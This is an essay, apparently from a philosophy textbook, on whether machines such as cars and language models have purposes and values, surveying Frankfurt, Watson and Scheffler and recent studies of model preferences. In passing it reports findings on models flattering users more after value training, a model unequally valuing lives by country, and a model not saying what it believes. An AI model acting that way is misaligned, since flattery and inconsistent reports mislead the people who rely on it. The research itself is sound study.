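One might count only ancestors whose organs were favoured by selection for doing the same thing. Nanay thinks this restriction tacitly reintroduces the notion of function. But it seems reasonable for a defender of Millikan to reply that the restriction mentions only past causes and effects, and that to have a function is simply to have such a history. Nanay also says his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

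Searle's reply works against Dennett's premise, but it doesn't rescue the proposal about cars. Suppose he is right that we didn't get our purposes from anyone else. A stone didn't get any purposes from anyone else either, and it has none. So something more must give people purposes of their own. It must be something about what people are like, which leaves open whether a machine could be like that too, whoever built it.

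*Artefacts*, a section of an online textbook on AI and philosophy, gives an example of an artefact that would clearly have purposes of its own. If biochemists made a human being from scratch, with the same kind of cells as everyone else, she would presumably have pains and desires like everyone else. Her makers would have had their reasons for making her, but her desires, such as thirst, would be her own. Searle can agree, because he asks whether a thing has the brain's causal powers, not whether somebody made it. So the fact that a car was designed does not show that it has no purposes of its own, and anyone who thinks it has none needs to identify something it lacks.

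### What would make a purpose the machine's own

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa thinks that AI systems can pursue goals by themselves, and even set some, but only as sub-goals of what their designers want. She describes a program that monitors people's mental health. When it is unsure how much danger a user is in, it may assume the worst and suggest a helpline. The designers need not have anticipated that user's exact words, but the decision makes sense only because they wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa says the same would be true of artificial organisms that reproduced, if scientists had designed them to do so because it was cheaper than building each generation.

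This describes the program well, and also the car that finds a way round a fallen tree to reach the station. But it mostly explains where their goals came from. A woman may have become a doctor because her parents wanted her to, but being a doctor may now be her own ambition. Three things might similarly make a machine's goals its own.

Dretske thought that engineers couldn't build a machine with original intentionality from the start, but that a machine might acquire it through learning. For example, a fuel gauge might compare its readings with the number of litres the driver puts in at each stop, and correct its scale. After a year, a certain voltage in its circuit would stand for 15 litres, though no engineer had decided that it should. On Dretske's theory, the gauge has arguably acquired this meaning on its own. But it still has the job of measuring fuel, which the engineers gave it,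 so learning seems able to give a machine new meanings more easily than new aims.

A thing may have purposes of its own if it has to maintain itself. Running out of petrol is a problem for a car's driver but doesn't harm the car, which can stand in a garage for years, whereas an animal that runs out of water dies. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* suggests that life has a goal but no function. The parts of a cell have functions because they help to keep it going, but the cell as a whole needn't have one. The paper *Consciousness* argues that further goals, such as satisfying felt needs, appeared when animals became conscious.

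Dennett's robot repairs and refuels itself for the sake of the sleeper. If the capsule failed in 2200 and the sleeper died, but the robot went on looking for energy for another two centuries, it would be odd to say that the robot was still only serving her purposes. Searle would presumably answer that its survival, like the plant's, is just something that happens. If so, keeping itself going isn't enough to give the robot a purpose, though it does mean that things can go well or badly for the robot independently of anyone who uses it.

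The remaining possibility is that the machine can revise its instructions. *Artefacts* describes a medical program that has asked about a patient's symptoms. If the user asks why, it names the hypothesis it is testing. If the user keeps asking, it gives successively higher goals, ending with the goal of producing the answer the user requested. A doctor could go on to say that she wants to ease suffering or finds the disease fascinating, and she might refuse to continue if the tests were harming the patient.

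A programmer could add a rule that stops the tests when they become dangerous. The program would then depart from the user's request, but only by obeying a different instruction. People get their standards from parents, teachers and their own biology, so requiring a machine to revise its instructions by standards that nobody gave it would demand something that people don't do either. A more reasonable requirement is that the makers' goals no longer explain what the machine does, and some other goal does.

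A fault alone wouldn't meet this requirement. If cruise control closes the throttle on hills, it defeats its makers' purpose, but supposing that the car has a new purpose doesn't help anyone predict what else it will do. Dennett's robot would be different if it abandoned its sleeper to help another robot. It might carry fuel to its ally, stand guard over it and avoid places where the two would be separated. To predict what it would do next, people would have to ask what the robot was trying to achieve, because its builder's wishes would be no guide to this behaviour.

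## The difference between having an aim and having a value

A robot that abandoned its sleeper to carry fuel to another robot would have an aim that no longer came from its builder. To say that it also values the other robot would be a further claim, because people often pursue things they don't value. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees nothing good in hurting his opponent, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

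Watson adds that knowing a person wants something is not enough to tell whether she values it. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because she enjoys eating. Whether she values eating depends on why she wants to eat and how this fits with her other ends. So even if we knew for certain what a machine was trying to achieve, we would need a separate argument to show that the machine valued it.

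### Two cars and a driver

Philosophers disagree about what such an argument would have to show. Three cases help to compare their answers. One is the familiar cruise control with its set speed of 100 km/h. Another is a car that trades its passengers' comfort against fuel. For each way of driving the next stretch of road, it calculates

score = a × comfort − b × fuel,

where comfort is a rating out of 10, fuel is in litres, and a and b are weights that the engineers have chosen. The car then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose that on one hilly stretch it can either drive gently, with a comfort rating of 9 and 0.8 litres of fuel, or keep up its speed through the bends, with a rating of 5 and 0.6 litres. (All these figures are invented.)

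| Weights | Score for driving gently | Score for keeping up speed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 10 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Drives gently |
| a = 1, b = 30 | 9 − 24 = −15 | 5 − 18 = −13 | Keeps up speed |

Keeping up speed saves 0.2 litres of fuel but loses 4 points of comfort. The saving is worth only 2 points if b is 10, but 6 points if b is 30. Someone who watched enough of the car's choices could work out b without seeing the formula, much as researchers infer the preferences of AI systems from their choices.

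The remaining case is a driver on an empty road at night, where the limit is 100 km/h. She would love to do 140, and some nights she does, even though she thinks it is wrong because she might kill someone.

### Caring which desire wins

In a 1971 essay reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained what makes someone a person, and his explanation can also serve as one account of valuing. He calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, so as to understand them better, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He calls this a second-order volition.

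Frankfurt compares two drug addicts, each of whom wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always gives in. The other has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. The unwilling addict loses when he gives in to the craving, whereas the other has "no stake in the conflict". Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for anyone without second-order volitions, including very young children and all non-human animals that have desires.

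The driver wants to act on her desire to keep to the speed limit, though on some nights she acts on her desire to speed instead, so she is not a wanton. On this account, she values keeping to the limit but not speeding, because she does not want to act on her desire to speed.

The cruise control fails Frankfurt's test because, even if it has a desire to get back to 100, it has no desire about that desire. The car with the formula also fails, although it trades comfort off against fuel. Frankfurt allows that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, and the car does no more than that. If an engineer changes b from 10 to 30, the car will favour fuel where it used to favour comfort, and it will have no preference about the change.

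An engineer could give the car a desire about what moves it, or at least something that works like one. She might add a program that records which consideration decides each choice, and increases the weight given to comfort whenever other considerations have decided more than seven of the last ten. The car would then act as though it wanted comfort to be what moved it. But it is hard to believe that such a small addition would make the car value comfort.

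Watson objects to Frankfurt that second-order desires are just more desires, so adding them only increases the number in competition. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires prevailed, and would then be what Frankfurt calls a wanton about them. Frankfurt replies that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Watson thinks this would be arbitrary if it meant only refusing to go further. If identifying with a desire involves some further commitment, then that commitment, rather than the desire's being second-order, explains why the desire is specially hers.

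This objection seems right. Frankfurt himself says in a footnote that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that people may form them capriciously. Both cars lack second-order volitions, but a machine could have them without valuing anything.

### Judging what is worth doing

Watson thinks that people don't usually begin by asking which of their desires they want to act on. They ask which course of action is most worth pursuing. In his 1975 account, to value something is to judge it good, and anyone who does so also wants it to some extent. He distinguishes two systems in a person:

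- Her valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what it would be best to do.
- Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act.

The two must overlap a good deal. If something a person claimed to value never inclined her to act, that would be evidence that she didn't value it. But they can differ, as when the driver judges it best to stay at 100 and does 140. Even if she sees some good in the thrill of speed, her desire to speed fails Watson's condition, because its strength doesn't reflect how much she thinks speeding is worth.

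The cruise control fails because it doesn't rank anything. The car with the formula ranks its options, but Watson says that an agent must "rank them in terms of worth" to be capable of acting freely. Whether the car does this depends on where its ranking comes from. On a view that Watson associates with David Hume, reason only calculates which action scores highest, given a number for how desirable each outcome is. It can do this equally well with any numbers and doesn't determine what they should be. On a view that Watson takes from Plato, reason also determines what is worth having and how much it is worth.

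The car fits the first of these views exactly. It can calculate that driving gently scores −15, but it can't consider whether a litre of fuel is really worth 30 points of a passenger's comfort. It may not even be able to understand the question, because it has never been uncomfortable. Watson thinks that someone with no appetite for food could never fully understand the value that most people attach to dining.

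A being could have values without any inner conflict. Watson says that God, as people traditionally conceive of him, always does what he judges best, because his judgement is his only source of motivation. Watson thinks that animals also have only one source, appetite and perhaps passion, but that they have no values. So the fact that the car always does what its formula ranks highest, unless something breaks, isn't enough to explain why it has no values. The driver's inner conflict is still good evidence that she has values as well as desires.

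It also makes no difference on this account that engineers chose the car's weights. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson admits that neither Frankfurt's account nor his own deals with brainwashing. Someone might get all her values from indoctrination and still judge things by them. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes a related objection, that unless Watson can give reasons for holding one set of values rather than another, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. This might suggest that the driver is no better off than the car, since her judgements also rest on something she can't justify.

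Watson says that people can reject some of their ends only from the standpoint of others, so they can't step outside all their values at once. The driver, for example, cares about the limit on her road for the sake of the people it protects, so she might stop caring about it if she learned that it was a clerical error. The car can't use either of its two weights to criticise the other.

Watson later decided that valuing something is not the same as judging it good. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, quotes him as writing in 1987 that judging something good "has no invariable connection with motivation". For example, someone may sincerely judge that the Icelandic sagas are valuable without being drawn to them at all.

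### Being open to loss

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes what such a person lacks. According to Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, valuing something normally involves at least four things:

1. believing that it is valuable;
2. being liable to feel various emotions about it, depending on what happens;
3. experiencing those emotions as merited;
4. being disposed to treat certain facts about it as reasons to act.

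Kubala illustrates these conditions with someone who values going to the opera. She thinks it worthwhile, is ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and is disappointed when bad weather stops a performance. She isn't embarrassed by these feelings, and she gives opera some priority when she makes plans. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Scheffler said that on his account, valuing isn't simply a kind of desiring or believing. His account also implies that people can value only some of the things whose value they recognise, because valuing takes emotional investment. In *One Life to Lead*, a review of a later book by Scheffler in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel quotes him as saying that "only a person who valued nothing could achieve emotional invulnerability".

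The driver meets all four conditions with respect to other people's safety. She believes it matters, and the chance that someone is on the road gives her a reason to slow down. She would be horrified if she hit anyone, and when she has been speeding she feels guilty and thinks she deserves to. She fails the third condition with respect to speeding, because she is ashamed of the excitement she feels at 140 km/h.

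Kubala argues that someone can value a thing without believing it is worthwhile. He imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is worthless but is living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. Rafael starts watching matches and talking about the players, and feels frustrated when Spain score against Germany in the final. He finds these feelings appropriate but still says, if asked, that football is not a worthy pursuit. Kubala thinks he values it anyway. The driver's love of speed differs because she thinks speeding is wrong, not merely worthless, and her feelings about it trouble her.

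If Kubala is right, valuing depends more heavily on emotions and on seeing reasons to act, which makes it harder to show that a machine values something. An engineer can easily make a machine print "Comfort is valuable", but that would be no evidence that the machine was prone to disappointment.

The cruise control meets none of the four conditions. The car with the formula comes closest to meeting the fourth, since a loss of comfort counts against an option, as a reason would, but the resemblance is slight. Scheffler thinks there is almost a conceptual connection between valuing something and wanting it to last. He asks people to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die at a normal age. Few would be indifferent, although they would not be there to see it. The car considers comfort only when choosing how to drive the next stretch of road. If a passenger gets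 out with a bad back, nothing in the car registers this as a loss.

The car also fails the emotional conditions. It carries out the best available option in exactly the same way whether that option scores −13 or 1, so a low score is not a simple form of disappointment.

It may seem unfair to require emotions of a machine, since Scheffler says only that valuing *normally* involves them, and he is describing people. A machine without feelings might judge its own weights and reject some as mistaken. It would satisfy Watson's account but not Scheffler's, and people might reasonably disagree about whether this counted as valuing. Metapsychology's *Agency and Answerability*, a review of Watson's essays, reports that he later distinguished what people care about from what they value or endorse as an end. In these terms, one could say the machine had values but didn't care about anything. The car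 with the formula is a much easier case because it fails on all three accounts.

### Values that designers build in

Some philosophers of technology say that artefacts embody values, in a sense that doesn't require a mind. A speed limiter might embody the value of safety in this sense, and so might a seat-belt interlock, which prevents the engine from starting until the driver fastens her belt.

Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue in *Can technology embody values?* that an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and its design enables it to contribute to that value. A sea dyke embodies safety because its engineers designed it to protect people from floods and it can. A kitchen knife may contribute to health by cutting bread, but it doesn't embody health because nobody designed it for that. By this standard the interlock embodies safety, unless its sensor is so badly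 designed that it can't detect the belt. As with a derived purpose, the value depends on what somebody wanted the device to do.

Suppose one factory designs a speed limiter to save fuel, and another copies it exactly but intends the copies to prevent crashes. Oddly, the account implies that the copies embody safety and the originals do not, even if both prevent the same number of crashes. The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that nobody could tell by examining an artefact which values it embodies. Design documents might help, but the people who worked on a device may have had different intentions, and it is unclear whose count. Klenk also objects that the account fixes an artefact's values when people design it. If a hire company found that its fuel-saving limiters also saved lives, and kept them for that reason, the limiters would still not embody safety.

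Klenk bases his own account on affordances, a psychological term for what a thing allows someone to do in given circumstances. A chair affords sitting, and it affords lifting to anyone strong enough. In Klenk's view, an artefact embodies a positive value if there is reason to welcome what it affords, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose it. An assault rifle embodies a negative value because it makes killing easy. This would be true even on an uninhabited planet, since people could use the rifle to kill if they were there. On this account, the two factories' limiters embody the same values in the same circumstances, and these values can change with the circumstances.

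Klenk recognises a difficulty with this account, which is that artefacts afford far too many things. He mentions a comic film about a murderer who spends years attacking his victim with a spoon. A spoon affords killing, but it surely doesn't embody the same negative value as a rifle, so the account needs some way to measure degrees.

Safety devices raise another problem, because many of them work by taking abilities away. A limiter prevents a driver from doing 140, and an interlock prevents her from setting off without a belt. One can redescribe the limiter as enabling her to obey the law without watching the speedometer. But the interlock could also stop a driver with a jammed buckle from escaping a forest fire. Klenk can say that it embodies both a positive and a negative value. The claim that it embodies safety is then incomplete unless it specifies for whom and in what conditions.

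The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that artefacts carry values. People who hold this view accept that what someone does with an artefact can be good or bad, but deny that the artefact itself can be. They can treat "the interlock embodies safety" as a loose way of saying that its engineers valued safety and that drivers are safer when they wear belts. One might object that the interlock's good effects don't depend on the driver's good intentions, since it works even on a driver who cares nothing about safety. Pitt could reply that the effects depend on the engineers' intentions.

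Pitt's view is simpler, and it leaves out little if we add that designers are responsible for what their devices make likely. All sides can agree on what the engineers intended, what the interlock does and whether this is good. They disagree about whether to attribute a value to the interlock itself, but none needs to assume that safety matters to it.

### Three meanings of "this car values safety"

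Someone who says that a car values safety may mean any of three things:

- Its makers built it to promote safety.
- It behaves as though safety mattered to it.
- Safety matters to it.

A car can have an aim without having a value. Engineers design the seat-belt interlock to protect the driver by preventing the engine from starting until the belt is fastened, but the interlock responds only to a switch in the buckle. If the driver fastens the belt behind her back and sits in front of it, the engine starts. Anyone who expected the interlock to act as though it valued her safety would wrongly predict that the engine would stay off.

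A car can also behave as though safety mattered to it when it was designed for another purpose. Suppose a company programs its cars to keep repair bills and compensation payments as low as possible. The cars slow down near schools, leave plenty of room for cyclists and avoid icy roads. People who treat them as concerned about safety will predict their behaviour well for years. But if the law stopped requiring the company to compensate cyclists, and the company updated the cost figures the cars use, they would start to pass cyclists much more closely. This would show that safety had only been a means of saving money.

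Other cars might continue to leave room for cyclists no matter what they had to give up to do so. That would be good evidence that they had safety as an aim, but it would not show that safety mattered to them, any more than the cruise control's persistence shows that 100 km/h matters to it. To show that, we would need the kind of evidence that distinguishes the driver from the car with the formula. For example, a car might find that one of its own rules was endangering people and reject the rule for that reason, although nobody had told it to look for such faults. This would be some evidence that it judged its rules by their purpose. On Scheffler's account, for safety to matter to it, the car would also have to be capable of something like distress if it killed someone.

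It is easy to mistake an aim for a value because the same words can describe either. A salesman who says that a car values safety can support his claim with the engineers' plans and crash test results. If a customer concludes that the car would be sorry to hurt anyone, she is taking "values" in a different sense, and the plans and test results are not evidence for her conclusion.

People make the same mistake about one another. A man who will lose his licence if he commits one more offence may drive as carefully as anyone, although he cares nothing for other people's safety. It is also a mistake to infer from dangerous driving that the driver doesn't care about safety. The driver who does 140 on the empty road feels guilty when she gets home because other people's safety does matter to her.

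## Language models that follow instructions

Unlike the cars in the earlier examples, a language model can tell people what it values. If someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude whether honesty matters, it usually says yes and gives reasons. That answer alone is weak evidence that it values honesty, because an engineer could make a car print the same sentence. But these systems also carry out instructions that nobody anticipated, and when researchers ask them to choose between outcomes, their choices can look quite orderly.

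Developers usually make a chatbot by first training a large network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. People or other AI systems then rate its answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A company that rewards honest answers has built its model to promote honesty, much as engineers built the seat-belt interlock to promote safety. In that sense, the model clearly "values honesty". It is harder to tell whether it behaves as though honesty mattered to it in a wide range of situations, and harder still to tell whether honesty does matter to it.

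*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post from 2024, argues that language models already differ from tools, because people have to treat a model as someone they are talking to if they want useful answers, whereas they learn nothing new by treating a hammer as an agent. A commenter replied that people who say a thermostat wants the room warm don't expect it to make long-term plans, so in practice they take a different intentional stance towards thermostats than towards human beings. This seems right, and it means that "the model values honesty" predicts little until someone spells out what behaviour to expect.

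### Inner representations

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models have inner states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think that beliefs and desires require both. They are confident about the representations, and argue that models meet five conditions taken from rival philosophical theories:

- The inner states carry information about the world.
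- They help to cause what the model does.
- The model reasons with them roughly as people reason with beliefs.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- A process of selection shaped them.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never received the rules or saw a board, but it usually produced legal moves. The researchers trained a second program, a probe, to identify from the model's inner activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Since a probe might pick up information that the model never uses, the researchers also altered the inner activity to change what was on a square. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board, even when they were illegal in the real game.

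Goldstein and Levinstein find similar evidence for the other conditions. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, could match blues to numerical colour codes after seeing examples only of reds, so its concepts of colour seem to have the right structure. In 2025, researchers tracing the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it activated possible rhyme words before writing the line leading up to them. As for selection, training keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

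Cruise control meets most of these conditions to a small degree. Its speed reading carries information, moves the throttle and rises and falls with the car's speed, and manufacturers chose the design for that reason. It does worst on reasoning, because it can only subtract the reading from the set speed. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but they think the case for language models is much stronger because the models meet them to a higher degree. This places the models further along the progression that Dennett illustrates with his improved thermostat.

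Other reported results are less impressive. Some models that have learned that A is B can't work out that B is A. Othello-GPT may find legal moves by applying thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. It would still represent the board, but its use of the representation would look less like reasoning.

### Three sceptical arguments

Some sceptics say that a model trained only on text has never encountered a cat, so nothing inside it can be about cats. Bender and Koller (2020) imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Bender and Koller think that when one islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus will have no idea what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they reply to the sceptics that cats caused people to write about cats,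 and this writing shaped the model. A thing does not have to directly cause whatever represents it. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a fall in pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Many models now take in images as well as text.

Sceptics also argue that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together using statistical patterns because training rewards them only for predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that human thinking also relies heavily on learned patterns, so the argument would count against human understanding too. They add, as List does following Levinstein and Herrmann, that representing the world can help a model to predict text.

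The remaining argument is that models merely memorise answers. Goldstein and Levinstein counter it with a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a model on a kind of clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2). At first the model got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it did well on new ones too. The researchers found that it was adding the numbers by placing them round a circle.

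These are good replies to the claim that models can't represent anything, but they don't show that a model wants anything. Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would rather win than lose.

### Stable goals or a part in a play

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. They don't think a chatbot's lack of a body matters, since a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They are also impressed by programming agents, models that can write and test software over many steps and change their plans when something fails. But the user sets an agent's goal, and Goldstein and Levinstein say current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Training may also have given these models competing tendencies instead of one ordered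 set of aims.

They worry most that a small change in a question can produce very different behaviour, and they suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. The second is that all the different answers come from a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes.

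In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues instead compared a chatbot to someone playing a part. In the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user makes it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. On this view, a chatbot that says it values honesty is playing a character who values honesty. People can use the character's beliefs and desires to predict what the chatbot will say next, as they can with a character in a play. But Shanahan doesn't think the model has wishes of its own, whereas an actor does.

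This is a version of the useful fiction that the passenger could adopt about her car, and it explains why a new prompt can bring new opinions. It can be tested by giving models different parts. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two psychological questionnaires. One had 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other had 42 questions about matters such as human nature, authority and the purpose of life. With no part to play, a model's answers to the first varied little over ten attempts. The researchers then added one sentence, such as "You are a philosopher" or "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes." These sentences barely changed the answers about the world. They had a larger effect on the longer questionnaire, and the tax evader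 changed the most answers. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play that part on the first questionnaire.)

So some of the answers seem to change with the part the model plays, while others mostly stay the same. A car with a switch for "comfort" and "economy" would show the same pattern. The switch might raise b, the weight the car's formula gives to fuel, from 10 to 30 without changing the speed limiter. Lopez-Sola and colleagues claim only that a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Their results support that kind of claim about how models behave, but leave open whether anything matters to the models.

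### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the much bolder claim that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

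They assumed that each outcome, x, has an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose, with invented figures, that x has an average utility of 1.2 and y has 0.2, and that each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose x about 84 times in 100. If utilities chosen to fit some of a model's answers also predict its other answers, its preferences are coherent.

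The fit improved as models grew larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, also became rarer, which is another sign of coherence. If a model answered by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

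This is good evidence that the models behave, at least when answering such questions, as though some outcomes mattered more to them than others. But the car that trades comfort against fuel passes the same tests more easily. It gives each option a score, so its choices can never form a cycle, and a utility function fits them perfectly. The car weighs only two quantities, but a program containing a list of 500 numbers, one for each outcome, could answer all 124,750 possible pairs without contradicting itself, and nobody would think that it cared about the outcomes.

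Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates and found, for example, that GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The car has an exchange rate too, since a litre of fuel counts as much as 10 points of comfort when b is 10. People can therefore learn something important about how a system will behave from its exchange rate, whether or not anything matters to the system.

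### When a model may answer "no preference"

A month later, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether such measurements describe the models at all. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied only the format, reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its words. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (one standard deviation, or 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

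The researchers also asked the models to choose between 600 pairs of job application letters. The letters in each pair had the same content but expressed opposite cultural attitudes, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences shifted when they had to give reasons before answering, and when the prompt called them career coaches instead of hiring managers. The largest effect of asking for reasons was on the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks, at 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

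They then returned to the value of lives in different countries. When GPT-4o had to favour one country or the other, it produced an unequal ranking, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When it could also answer "No preference", it gave that answer for every pair of the 11 countries.

A forced choice can suggest a preference that the car's formula doesn't contain. Suppose the car gives Acacia Avenue, Baker Street and Cedar Lane the same score and breaks ties alphabetically. Someone who saw only its choices would find a consistent preference for Acacia Avenue over Baker Street and for Baker Street over Cedar Lane.

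But breaking ties can't fully explain the earlier result. Mazeika and colleagues also varied the number of lives, and a system that only broke ties between countries would always save the larger group. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so they haven't shown that GPT-4o would treat ten lives in one country as worth more than one in another. They did find that its preference between countries depends on the form of the question, which is evidence against even the modest claim that it generally behaves as though lives in some countries mattered more.

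Their results also count against the suggestion that a model with unstable answers has a stable wish to please the user. A user has no obvious reason to want a different opinion when the same answers appear in the opposite order. Someone could always invent a reason, much as Dennett invented a belief and a desire to explain why a lectern stays where it is.

### The claim of an intrinsic value system

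In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim to confirm that models have an intrinsic value system, although they accept that the models' answers fluctuate. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They placed people and models in the same space, which has ten dimensions, including power, tradition and benevolence. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they represented each model as a cloud of answers instead of a single point.

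Most models' answers lay outside the human range. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from the nearest country. About 92% of the squared gap came from a difference in average answers. The models' answers were also less varied. Of 21 representative models, 11 had a smaller spread than the people of any country in the survey. The researchers conclude that models fluctuate around a stable core.

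They define a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" in its judgements across different contexts. By that definition, the car with the formula has values too. If a manufacturer sold a thousand such cars with b set to 30, and researchers compared them with a thousand drivers, the cars would form a tight cluster, perhaps well outside the range of human drivers. Zhang and colleagues report that a prompt is enough to change some of the models' values, while others require further training. Similarly, a driver can flip a switch in the car, but only an engineer can rewrite its formula.

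"Intrinsic" can therefore mislead a reader who remembers that Searle used the word for mental states that a thing really has. Zhang and colleagues mean only that a tendency persists when the prompt changes. Part of their evidence has little to do with values. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji accompanied a tweet, and found that the models often repeated the same wrong answer, as a fuel gauge with a jammed float also does.

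### What would separate a model from the car

If a fixed formula can pass all these tests, distinguishing a model from the car requires different evidence. The model's apparent beliefs, aims and values might stay the same when the wording changes, carry over to new tasks, or influence choices that involve giving something up. Evidence might also come from inner states that cause the behaviour.

The car may seem to be ahead on stability, since nobody can confuse it by rephrasing a question. But it never has to recognise the same option under a new description. With b at 30, the car kept up its speed on the hilly stretch instead of driving gently. If a new fuel meter reports the 0.8 litres for driving gently and the 0.6 litres for keeping up speed in imperial gallons, they become 0.176 and 0.132, and the scores become

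9 − (30 × 0.176) = 3.72 and 5 − (30 × 0.132) = 1.04.

The car now drives gently, although nothing about the journey has changed. A language model would pass a test that the car fails if it gave the same answer in litres and gallons because it understood that both described the same amount of fuel.

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, tested a demanding kind of stability. They took about 115,000 pairs of opposed requests from Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. For example, one request asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other asks why it believes that they are necessary and even beneficial. Another model then judges how far the two answers agree, from −2 to 2, and the researchers convert the average to a score out of 100. Some of their results were:

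| Model | Consistency score | Answers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.1% |

A low score doesn't prove that a model has no values. A barrister can argue either side of a case, and a model that writes both essays has done what the user asked. A high score proves little by itself, because two refusals count as complete agreement, so a program that refused every request should get 100. Claude Sonnet 4's score is more informative because it refused few requests, though it also said in nearly a quarter of its answers that it lacked information. At most, the test shows that some models in 2025 behaved as though they had a position that they would not drop on request.

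Transfer is harder for a fixed formula, because raising b changes only how the car drives. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found that training a language model to express one value also led it to express related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. They fine-tuned eight open models on example answers that expressed one of 15 values, such as honesty, empathy or privacy, and then gave them 6,360 new writing requests about political issues. Training in positive values also made models respond more safely to harmful requests.

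The car with the formula could not pass this test, but the result concerns what models express. Arora and colleagues define AI values as traits that show in a model's text, and deny that AI systems have agency or beliefs as people do. It would be more telling if a model trained to be honest in conversation also reported, unprompted, that the program it had just written failed a test. Arora and colleagues also found that training in any of the 15 values made the models use more human-sounding language about themselves and flatter users more. Users may then be readier to credit them with minds, whether or not anything else about them has changed.

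Choices that require a model to give something up help to show whether its stated preferences affect what it does. A person who says she values the opera but never gives up an evening for it may be mistaken about herself. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies how the method of questioning affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences, notes that models' stated preferences often differ from what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore made twenty models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. One test offered a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. All twenty models had similar preferences among questions and among tasks from various occupations.

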